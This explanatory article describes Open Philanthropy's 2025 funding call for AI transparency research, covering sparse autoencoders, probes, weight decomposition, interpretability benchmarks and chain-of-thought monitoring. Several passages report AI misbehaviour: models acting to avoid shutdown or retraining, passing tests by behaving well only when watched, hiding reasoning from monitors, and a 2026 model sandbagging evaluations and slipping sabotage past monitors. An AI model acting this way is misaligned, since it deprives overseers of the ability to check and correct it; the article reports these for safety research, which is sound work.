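# Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call for research on model transparency

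## What the 2025 call was and why it included model transparency

On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, opened a call for research proposals in technical AI safety. This branch of machine-learning research tries to keep AI systems from acting against the intentions of their developers and users. Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro published the call. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. Seven of these were grouped as "model transparency", research that uses or explains what happens inside a neural network.

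A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on its examples. Engineers don't write the rules the network ends up following, and nobody can work them out just by looking at the weights. People who want to know whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, is safe to use therefore mostly test it and look at its answers. These tests give little reassurance if a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and much of the call concerned that possibility.

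### The terms of the call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set the typical grant at $50,000 to $5 million. Grants could pay for computing and access to commercial models, a project of six months to two years, a new university laboratory, or a new or existing research organisation. Overheads could not exceed 10% of direct costs, a tight limit for many universities, but the funder offered to make some grants as gifts if the university waived overheads on gifts. Open Philanthropy had substantially more than $40 million available if the applications were good enough.

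Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to respond within two weeks, and to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. New applicants could also apply during those three months, but they faced a higher bar. In the launch announcement, Open Philanthropy (2025) encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fitted, and described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding.

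The funder sorted the 21 areas into five clusters. Adversarial machine learning (five areas) covered exercises in which one team builds safety measures and another tries to break them. Sophisticated misbehaviour (five areas) included experiments on models that only pretend to accept their training. Model transparency had seven areas, "trust from first principles" had two, and the last cluster, a mix of conceptual work and long shots, had two. The funder starred its favourite topics and put a dagger on those with a high bar, which it advised applicants to avoid if they had a choice.

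The call marked eight areas with a star and three with a dagger. Transparency was the largest cluster, with a third of all the areas, but only one of its areas had a star, compared with four of the five in adversarial machine learning. The number of transparency areas is therefore a poor guide to how eager the funder was to pay for work on them.

### What researchers find inside a network

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one forward pass, a single run of the network, it takes the text so far and produces one more token. The text goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the text is "The capital of France is", the model's middle layers compute activations for "is", and its later layers turn them into a high score for "Paris".

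A feature is a variable that the network represents in its activations and uses in its computation. "This text is in French" is probably a feature, since a model that continues French text in French has to keep track of the language somehow, though not necessarily in a single number. Much of interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a network computes internally, starts from the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction, so the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the longer guide to the research areas, treated this as a hypothesis that still needed testing. It described the evidence of exceptions as weak in language models and strong in other kinds of network.

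Features are hard to find partly because of superposition, which means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A layer of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions overlap. Suppose "French" lies along (1, 0), "poetry" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "computer code" along (−0.5, −0.87), so that each is 120 degrees from the others. Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. A French news report gives the activations (1, 0), which read as 1 for French and −0.5 for both poetry and code. These readings are correct if later layers treat negative values as zero. A French poem gives (0.5, 0.87), so French and poetry each read 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. Superposition works as long as features seldom occur together, and the overlaps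 can be far smaller in a layer with thousands of dimensions. However, it means that no single number in the layer has one meaning.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build a lie detector, researchers might record the activations while a model writes a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then fit a weight to each activation value so that the weighted sum is high for falsehoods and low for truths. The detector then flags new text that produces a high sum. A flexible classifier can learn some properties from the data on its own, so a successful probe does not prove that the model represents the property. Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants looking for features guard against this by fitting the same probe to randomised labels and comparing the two accuracies.

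Probing is a white-box method, meaning it needs access to the model's weights or activations, while a black-box method needs only inputs and outputs. To catch a chatbot in a lie, a black-box monitor might use a second model to judge the finished answer, whereas a white-box monitor would run a probe while the chatbot writes. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that, as of early 2025, interpretability had found few real-world applications and researchers knew of few cases where it did better than black-box methods.

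### The seven areas and their markers

The funder expressed interest in "everything from useful kludges to new ideas for making models more transparent". In one line each, it asked for the following:

- Applications of white-box techniques (star): use a model's internals for a realistic task, such as steering its behaviour, and compare the result with the best black-box method.
- Activation monitoring (no mark): test how useful probes are for catching harmful actions while a model runs.
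- Finding feature representations (no mark): look for features, preferably by means other than the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
- Toy models for interpretability (no mark): build small, simplified networks that show one puzzling phenomenon of large ones clearly.
- Externalizing reasoning (no mark): train models that are weak in a single forward pass but much stronger when they write out a long chain of thought, the reasoning in text that comes before an answer.
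- Interpretability benchmarks (no mark): set standard tasks that a good interpretability method should be able to solve.
- More transparent architectures (dagger): design new language models that are easier to understand, and eventually build one at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small existing model.

The research areas on the list fit three views of what transparency funding should support. The first is that researchers should learn to understand existing models, which is the purpose of the work on features, toy models and benchmarks. The second is that building a readable model may be easier than deciphering an unreadable one, and the work on externalizing reasoning and more transparent architectures fits this view. White-box applications and activation monitoring fit the third view, that funding should produce tools that do a job better than methods that don't use the model's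 internals, whether or not anybody understands the whole model.

Open Philanthropy starred the practical view, which favours trying white-box methods on real goals. Its guide explained that the goals are worth reaching and that the attempt is a good way to improve the methods. More transparent architectures got a dagger because the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". The funder added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, so the dagger partly reflected doubt about its own judgement. It was still interested in readable models. Externalizing reasoning has much the same aim and carried no dagger, and even within the dagger area the funder was especially interested in models that reason in natural language.

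### The two motivations

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the whole call and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to those reasons.

The nearer concern was LLM agents that approach human ability at carrying out tasks over many steps. In early 2025 such agents could do some realistic tasks that take a person a few hours, but failed at many that take an expert a day. The funder thought it prudent to prepare for the chance that within a few years agents could automate most of what knowledge workers did at the time. If companies, governments or armies gave these agents real influence, an agent with goals of its own could do great harm. The funder called the evidence for this plausible but not conclusive. It pointed out that AI systems sometimes act strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained, and that developers had so far failed to build models that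 reliably follow their specifications. Researchers could respond by measuring the worst behaviour of current models, creating misaligned models in the lab to study them, and building a more rigorous science of how models think.

The more distant concern was superintelligence. Human-level AI systems could do AI research, and so speed up progress to well beyond human ability. The funder argued that most safety techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely and not pursuing long-term aims. For instance, training on human ratings fails once a model can deceive the raters. Using some AI systems to monitor others may fail if the systems can collude unnoticed, or can tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. The funder was far from confident that any existing technique would work on superintelligent systems, and did not expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem.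 It wanted a way to predict what a model will do in untested situations, and named transparency of a model's internal structure as one possible way to do this.

The seven transparency areas can be roughly divided between these concerns based on their descriptions, though the call did not do so itself. White-box applications and activation monitoring mostly address the nearer concern. The guide recommends probes for cases where a monitor that reads only text is weaker than the model it monitors, misses subtle faults or colludes with the model, and the first two could arise with agents no smarter than people. Externalizing reasoning also addresses the nearer concern, since a model that does most of its reasoning in text has less room to plan undetected in the forward pass. This benefit lasts only as long as the text accurately records the model's reasoning, so it is doubtful that the method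 could be relied on with a superintelligent model.

Work on features, toy models and benchmarks is more relevant to superintelligence, because it would mainly produce the principled understanding that the funder found missing, though it would also contribute to the science of how models think, which the funder wanted sooner. Work on more transparent architectures is also long-term, because a new design that matches Pythia-70m would still be very far from replacing a leading model.

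The neighbouring cluster, "Trust from first principles", was based on the observation that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theory. Its goal was to establish the same kind of trust in AI without requiring any human to understand a particular model in detail. Its two research areas were methods that use a model's activations to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling, and theory about why trained networks generalise well or badly.

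### Doubts about the balance of the list

Open Philanthropy wrote that its list of 21 areas leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change. It did not present the areas as the most important in the field.

The main public criticism was that the list included too little work on alignment in the strict sense, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intends. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raised this in the comments on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, though he welcomed the call. He considered only one area directly relevant to alignment, the search for alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail). He saw nearly everything else as either evaluation or basic science that might help later, and thought both deserved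 a lot of effort, but not all of it. Externalizing reasoning was the only transparency area he singled out as something that could make alignment easier, though he did not count it as directly relevant.

Shah would have added work on two training methods, debate and MONA. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess them better. In MONA, a model earns reward for each step that an overseer approves in advance and none for the eventual outcome, so it has no incentive to learn long schemes for gaming the result. He conceded that such experiments need nearly the most capable models and a great deal of computing, which suits the leading companies better than universities, and that they yield fewer papers per dollar. He still wanted academics to try, because there are so many more of them.

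Another commenter, whom Shah calls Fabien, doubted that funding this work would change much. If a training method makes models more useful, he argued, AI companies will find and adopt it without help from safety researchers. If it doesn't, they will ignore it, because the evidence that it reduces risk is too weak to justify using it. He had low confidence in this view, and later added a note that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

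Shah answered with the example of a coding model that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Its developers would blame the later bugs on bad luck rather than the training method, so they would have no reason to look for a better method. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah thought a more important reason was that a company that first tries MONA when it needs it will do it badly, and would do much better if it had already tried and refined it many times. By the end the two largely agreed, and differed mainly over how likely such hidden failures are in the systems that matter most.

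Fabien's question, whether companies would do the work anyway, also applies to transparency research, and Open Philanthropy had already asked it about one area, externalizing reasoning. Companies were by then selling models that reason at length in text, and Open Philanthropy thought some of these models' ability had already shifted from the forward pass to the chain of thought. It therefore sought only proposals in this area that would go further in that direction than commercial researchers already had reason to go.

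## The case for understanding existing models: features, toy models and benchmarks

The argument for studying existing models starts from Open Philanthropy's worry that a model could pass every test by behaving well only when it detects one. Such a model has to compute something like "this is a test" somewhere inside its network. An auditor who doesn't know which variables the model computes can't check for that one, and can't tell when a list of checks is complete. On this view, researchers should find the variables, study them in networks simple enough to understand fully, and agree on measures that show whether new methods beat old ones. This is a good argument for looking for the variables, but it gives no reason to expect that a network's computation breaks up into a list short enough to read.

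### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for finding features without labels. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number in z by a learned direction and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. For a French poem, z would ideally have one large entry for French, one for poetry and few others. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

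‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z multiplied by a constant, λ. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active and makes the approximation worse. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

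Open Philanthropy called SAEs a significant breakthrough but listed reasons not to settle for them. One was that the part of x an SAE fails to reproduce seems to matter to the model's computation, and this error doesn't seem to be going away as SAEs improve. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

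Feature splitting occurs because the penalty applies to the entries active on each token but not to the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE can therefore lower its training loss by replacing one broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, it might replace a direction for French with directions for French recipes, French law and French verse, even if the model itself uses a single variable for the language.

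SAEs also have trouble with two kinds of features that don't fit their assumptions. If a model stored the day of the week as a position around a circle, an SAE would have to cover the circle with separate directions, and nothing in its output would show that they belong together. Other features may not be sparse. Every token has a position in the text, for example, so a feature for position incurs the sparsity penalty at every token, which encourages the SAE to break it up or drop it during training.

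The funder asked applicants which of these blind spots they were addressing. It preferred substantially different methods over small changes that raise a score. Its suggestions included searching for non-linear features, merging narrow features back into broad ones, and decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations.

Finding non-linear features requires flexible probes, which are also the most likely to learn a property by themselves. Besides the comparison with shuffled labels, Open Philanthropy suggested fitting the same probe to the activations of a suitably randomised model. Suppose a probe recognises legal text with 95% accuracy, fits shuffled labels with only 55%, and reaches 93% on a network with random weights. The result on shuffled labels shows that the probe isn't simply memorising answers. But the random network has learned nothing about law, so the probe must be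 working from the words of the input, which any network passes along in some form. The 95% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the trained model represents "legal text". Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether a supposed feature held up on new data and whether changing it altered the model's output as expected. It exempted probes meant only for monitoring, because a monitor is useful even when it detects something the model doesn't represent.

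### How SAEs have performed since the call

The month the call opened, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a large test of SAE features as inputs to probes. They reasoned that a probe built from meaningful concepts should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to them. They then tested whether a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better final results by including SAE probes.

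With plenty of data, adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options would have slightly lowered the average score, and the practitioner would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples, when the classes were very unequal or when labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed in language or style from the training text. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

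Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how easily a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that used every token of the text beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens well. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is only a proxy, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might help probes very little. The result is strong evidence against using SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that their features are wrong.

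To test the features themselves, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in these activations, normally considered a decent reconstruction, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active entries, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. This is a problem for safety work, since a variable such as "this is a test" may be rare in ordinary text. It is probably not an inherent limit of the approach, though, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

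The same researchers trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, against 0.72. The least restricted version let each direction turn about 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. Even so, the scores are close enough that a high score can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own variables.

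### Toy models

Toy models let researchers study problems whose answers they already know. The best-known in this field is Elhage and colleagues' 2022 model of superposition. It compresses a list of feature values into fewer numbers and is trained to restore the list from them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of feature values, each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

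The best arrangement of five features in two dimensions spaces their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. For directions of length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a correction of −0.31 removes the two false positives. It also lowers the true reading to 0.69, but slightly longer directions can bring it back to 1.

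The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. The first and third directions add up to a vector that points exactly along the second. Before any correction, when only the first and third features are present, the network outputs 0.62 for the absent second feature and only 0.19 for each of the two present.

Whether this is tolerable depends on how often it happens. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more appear together on about one input in a thousand. A network that gave two features a dimension each and ignored the other three would miss at least one feature on about 3% of inputs, so superposition is the better choice. If each feature appeared on half of all inputs, two or more would appear together on 81% of them, and the network would do better to store fewer features without interference.

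Open Philanthropy saw two uses for toy models. One was to explain a puzzle about large models. A researcher might train small networks on data with a known structure to see which properties of the data cause feature splitting. Another might study whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is learning the task or only recognising something from its training. Applicants had to name the puzzle and say why it mattered.

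The other use is to reverse-engineer a small network completely, so that researchers can test their tools on a network they already understand. The standard example, which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, is a network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. The funder worried that the field might overfit to this network and similar ones, so it wanted researchers to solve other kinds, such as networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives.

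A method can work on toy models and fail on real ones. Researchers gave this objection a fair test with weight decomposition, which they developed on toy models and then applied to a language model.

### Decomposing the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original network. It works on weights rather than activations because the weights carry out the computation and the activations are its results. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold it, and deleting that component should change nothing on inputs where the fact is irrelevant. The call named this paper as work to build on. Jake Mendel co-wrote the paper and co-published the call.

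The method recovered the separate features in the toy model of superposition, but it required a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more reliable and reduced the compute needed, though still only for models slightly larger than before. This version divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activations lie along one direction, then adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output.

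In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied an improved version to a whole language model. A second network gives every piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers multiply the piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. They train the pieces and the importance scores so that the model's output hardly changes, whether r is random or an adversary picks it to do the most damage.

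This rule is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one general piece for French with many narrow ones and marked only one as important at a time. Random values of r would partly switch on the others, making the combined output much too strong, and training would penalise the split.

The target model had 67 million parameters, about the size of Pythia-70m. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 pieces, but it used about 10,000, and needed an average of 205 per token. When the researchers varied the maximum eightfold, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, filled dictionaries of almost any size. The researchers could also change which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single piece by hand. These are good results on the specific fault that Open Philanthropy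 criticized in its call.

The decomposition is much less convincing as a complete account of the model. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. That is similar to the GPT-4 figure for SAEs, although this method replaced nearly the whole network rather than one layer. An adversary could also wreck the output by adjusting only pieces rated unimportant, which is a more serious problem for auditing. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can exploit meaningless noise in unused parts of the network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

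The project supports both the case for toy models and the objection to them. Toy models with known answers let the researchers develop and check the method. But random values of r were enough in many toy settings, and the failures that made the adversary necessary appeared only in larger models.

It is also an open question whether the method would work on larger models. The decomposed model is more than a hundred times smaller than Llama-3.1 8B, itself a modest model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a variant that needs less computation because it decomposes only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs. This would suit an auditor who already knows which behaviour to investigate, but it doesn't produce the complete list of variables that motivated the search. A commenter on the forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*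 doubted that computation in transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, is sparse enough for such methods, but allowed that small transformers might have satisfying sparse explanations. Linda Linsefors, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, acknowledges a grant from Coefficient Giving, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention the 2025 call.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark for interpretability needs a known right answer, but nobody knows the true algorithm inside an LLM. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses transformers trained to run an algorithm the researchers chose. The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input but replace a component's activations with those from another input. They adjust the weights until the output matches what the algorithm would give if only that step had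 received the other input. They also swap the activations of components with no assigned step, and train the network so that these swaps don't affect the output. A good interpretability method should then identify the components that carry out the algorithm.

Open Philanthropy wanted more benchmarks of this kind but thought these networks were too neatly organized. Each step has its own component, so the benchmarks don't test whether a method can separate two computations that share one, which is probably common in real networks. The funder asked for networks with fewer constraints on their internal structure and suggested training them to run many algorithms at once.

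*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly tests methods on ordinary language models instead. Four authors acknowledge Open Philanthropy grants, again without naming the call. Part of the benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. In one task the model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to". The score measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The best method did fairly well on Gemma-2 2B, scoring 0.03 against 0.69 for random circuits. The best method was still imperfect on a network built in the InterpBench manner, where the true circuit is known, scoring 0.81 out of 1 at picking out the circuit's connections.

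The other part tests how well methods can locate a particular variable inside a model. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. If a model does the same, researchers should be able to replace that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47 and get 32 instead of 42. The best method achieved the expected result 65% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B and did no better than chance on Gemma-2. A low score may mean that the method missed the variable or that the model adds numbers without carrying.

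Other variables were easier to find, so they allow a more informative comparison between methods. On a multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that holds the position of the correct answer in Gemma-2. Averaged over layers, a method that learns directions using knowledge of the variable succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 63% for selecting from raw activation values and 51% for selecting from SAE features. SAE features were no better than raw activations on most of the benchmark, which agrees with the probing results.

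In a later competition based on MIB, methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better than earlier methods had, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This fits the funder's suspicion that some features are non-linear. It could also mean that a flexible method supplies part of the variable itself rather than finding it in the model. The comparison with a randomised model would help to distinguish these explanations.

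For SAEs, Open Philanthropy recommended comparing new techniques with old ones on SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures and found that two should not be used. One of these starts from a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male, removes the SAE features most closely tied to the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. With 500 features removed, this score got worse the longer an SAE trained. The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. An applicant who followed the funder's advice in 2025 could easily have picked a winner by luck, so the funder's warning against chasing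 small gains in benchmark scores looks wise. The most reliable measure came from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers artificial activations with known features as a complement. The main version has 16,384 features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. One type of SAE reconstructed these activations better by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. This failure would be very hard to detect in a real model. Because the benchmark builds every activation by adding up directions, it can show which SAE is best at finding linear features but not whether a language model's features are linear, a limitation much like the one the funder saw in InterpBench.

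## The case for building models that are easier to understand

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition to explain a network after training, but so far both methods leave much of the computation unexplained. The alternative is to change the training so that the finished network needs less explaining. Two areas of the 2025 call took this approach. Work on externalizing reasoning would move a model's reasoning from its activations into text. Work on more transparent architectures would keep the reasoning inside the network but arrange it so that researchers can follow it. In both cases researchers stop studying the models that people use, so the readable model has to be good enough to replace those models or similar enough that studying it reveals something about them.

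### Externalizing reasoning

Open Philanthropy wanted models that are weak in a single forward pass but strong with a long chain of thought. Such a model would have to write down any complicated plan for sabotage, where a monitor could read it.

Within a forward pass, a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A model with 50 layers therefore can't carry out more than 50 layers' worth of dependent steps without writing something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, concludes that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains. The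 paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning from habit and could stop without losing any ability.

In effect, the funder wanted to make more tasks too hard for the forward pass, so that models would have to reason in a chain of thought rather than do so out of habit. Applicants had to widen the gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought more than existing techniques did. They could compare their method with a model that already reasoned at length, such as DeepSeek r1, or do basic research on weaker models.

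One suggested project would have a leading model insert written reasoning into a training dataset before tokens that are hard to predict. Suppose a text contains "The train left at 9:40 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at 11:15". A model must do several steps of arithmetic internally to predict "11:15". The leading model might insert "95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes, an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and 35 minutes later it is 11:15". Each token now follows fairly easily from the ones before it. An extremely small model trained on such data might learn to reason in writing even though it couldn't otherwise produce coherent text. The small size is important because a large model could learn to write the same steps while working out the arrival time internally, and the written steps would then not show how it got the answer.

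A narrower project would make models write out their reasoning only when it concerns dangerous topics. Models reliably combine separate facts only when they write out the intermediate steps, so developers might filter the training data to make scheming impossible without a chain of thought. This should sacrifice less general ability, but developers would have to know in advance which facts a scheming model would need to combine.

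Open Philanthropy pointed out that even a faithful chain of thought may be incomplete, since much of a model's reasoning can happen in the forward pass. It also referred applicants to the problem of encoded reasoning, in which text that looks like ordinary language carries a hidden meaning.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Written reasoning has already proved useful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a review of what three leading companies publish on the subject.

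Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which readable reasoning can still mislead. First, a model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C, and checking whether a model that switches to C mentions the hint. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Altering the text and measuring the effect on performance helps to detect this. Third, the model may hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case performance should drop when researchers paraphrase the text. No leading company publishes results for a full set of such tests. Legibility is easier to measure, though legible reasoning can still be false. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*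 (2025) offers a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate legibility.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reported that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Most of these tests were adversarial, and Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations.

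OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in Astra's written reasoning, and took this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This supports the argument from necessity. But the range of tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded", according to a passage Davies and Bearman quote from its system card. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's results were more mixed. Its audits kept finding unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models, while its Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier version at controlling what it wrote.

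Changes in architecture could further weaken the argument from necessity. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token. If a 50-layer model ran ten of its layers eight times instead of once, it could do 120 layers' worth of steps before writing a token. Studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use them.

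OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, although Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI also told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned about such designs and advised developers to consider monitorability before adopting one.

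These developments strengthen the case for funding externalized reasoning. Commercial pressure had helped move reasoning into text, but by late 2026 some of it was pushing reasoning back out of text, and companies had less reason to do this research themselves. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers who rely on monitoring still need to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. A model that is weak in a single forward pass would help them show this. But the same commercial pressure makes companies less likely to adopt the results, because such a model would probably be slower and more expensive than one that reasons silently.

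### More transparent architectures

A new architecture that stays close to today's leading models is more likely to yield findings that apply to them and has a better chance of becoming competitive, but one that departs further may be much easier to understand. Open Philanthropy would consider projects at many points between these extremes. The smaller changes it suggested included eliminating superposition, dividing the network into modules that can each be understood separately, and rewarding the network for doing every computation as early as possible. With that reward, the late layers would contain only calculations that need many steps.

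The funder required new designs to eventually match Pythia-70m because toy models can't show whether a design makes language models more interpretable. Applicants also had to test whether their new model was more interpretable. If the design change was small, they could apply an established technique to both the new model and a conventional one and compare the results. Existing techniques might not suit a radical design, so applicants could instead look for behaviours that were easier to explain, or show that interpretability worked better on a practical task.

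The most radical suggestion was to replace part of a network with questions in plain language. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a language model and automatically generate a description of each feature, such as "this text is about cooking". They would then remove the layers below and have an LLM judge, for every token, whether each description applied. The autoencoder's decoder would turn the answers into activations for the remaining layers, which would need further training to recover some of the lost performance.

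This design would require an enormous amount of computation. With 16,000 features, a text of 1,000 tokens would require 16 million answers. Even if the LLM answered 100 questions at a time, it would have to run 160,000 times to process a page or two, and the further training would need a great many pages. The funder thought training such models would probably be too expensive and wanted only versions that overcame this problem. The design would also inherit the autoencoder's errors. The LLM answering the questions would still be opaque, so a reader could see what information reached the upper layers but not how the LLM had arrived at it.

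Open Philanthropy warned that converting a component into natural language is not by itself significant progress, because matrix multiplications can be described in words too. An English description such as "multiply the first activation by 0.31 and subtract twice the second" doesn't explain what the component is for.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this area, but it called the topic promising in principle. Good results from other researchers would therefore be a reason to lower the bar.

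### Weight-sparse transformers

The most important results so far came from OpenAI nine months after the call opened. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections and could not easily share a concept with many others.

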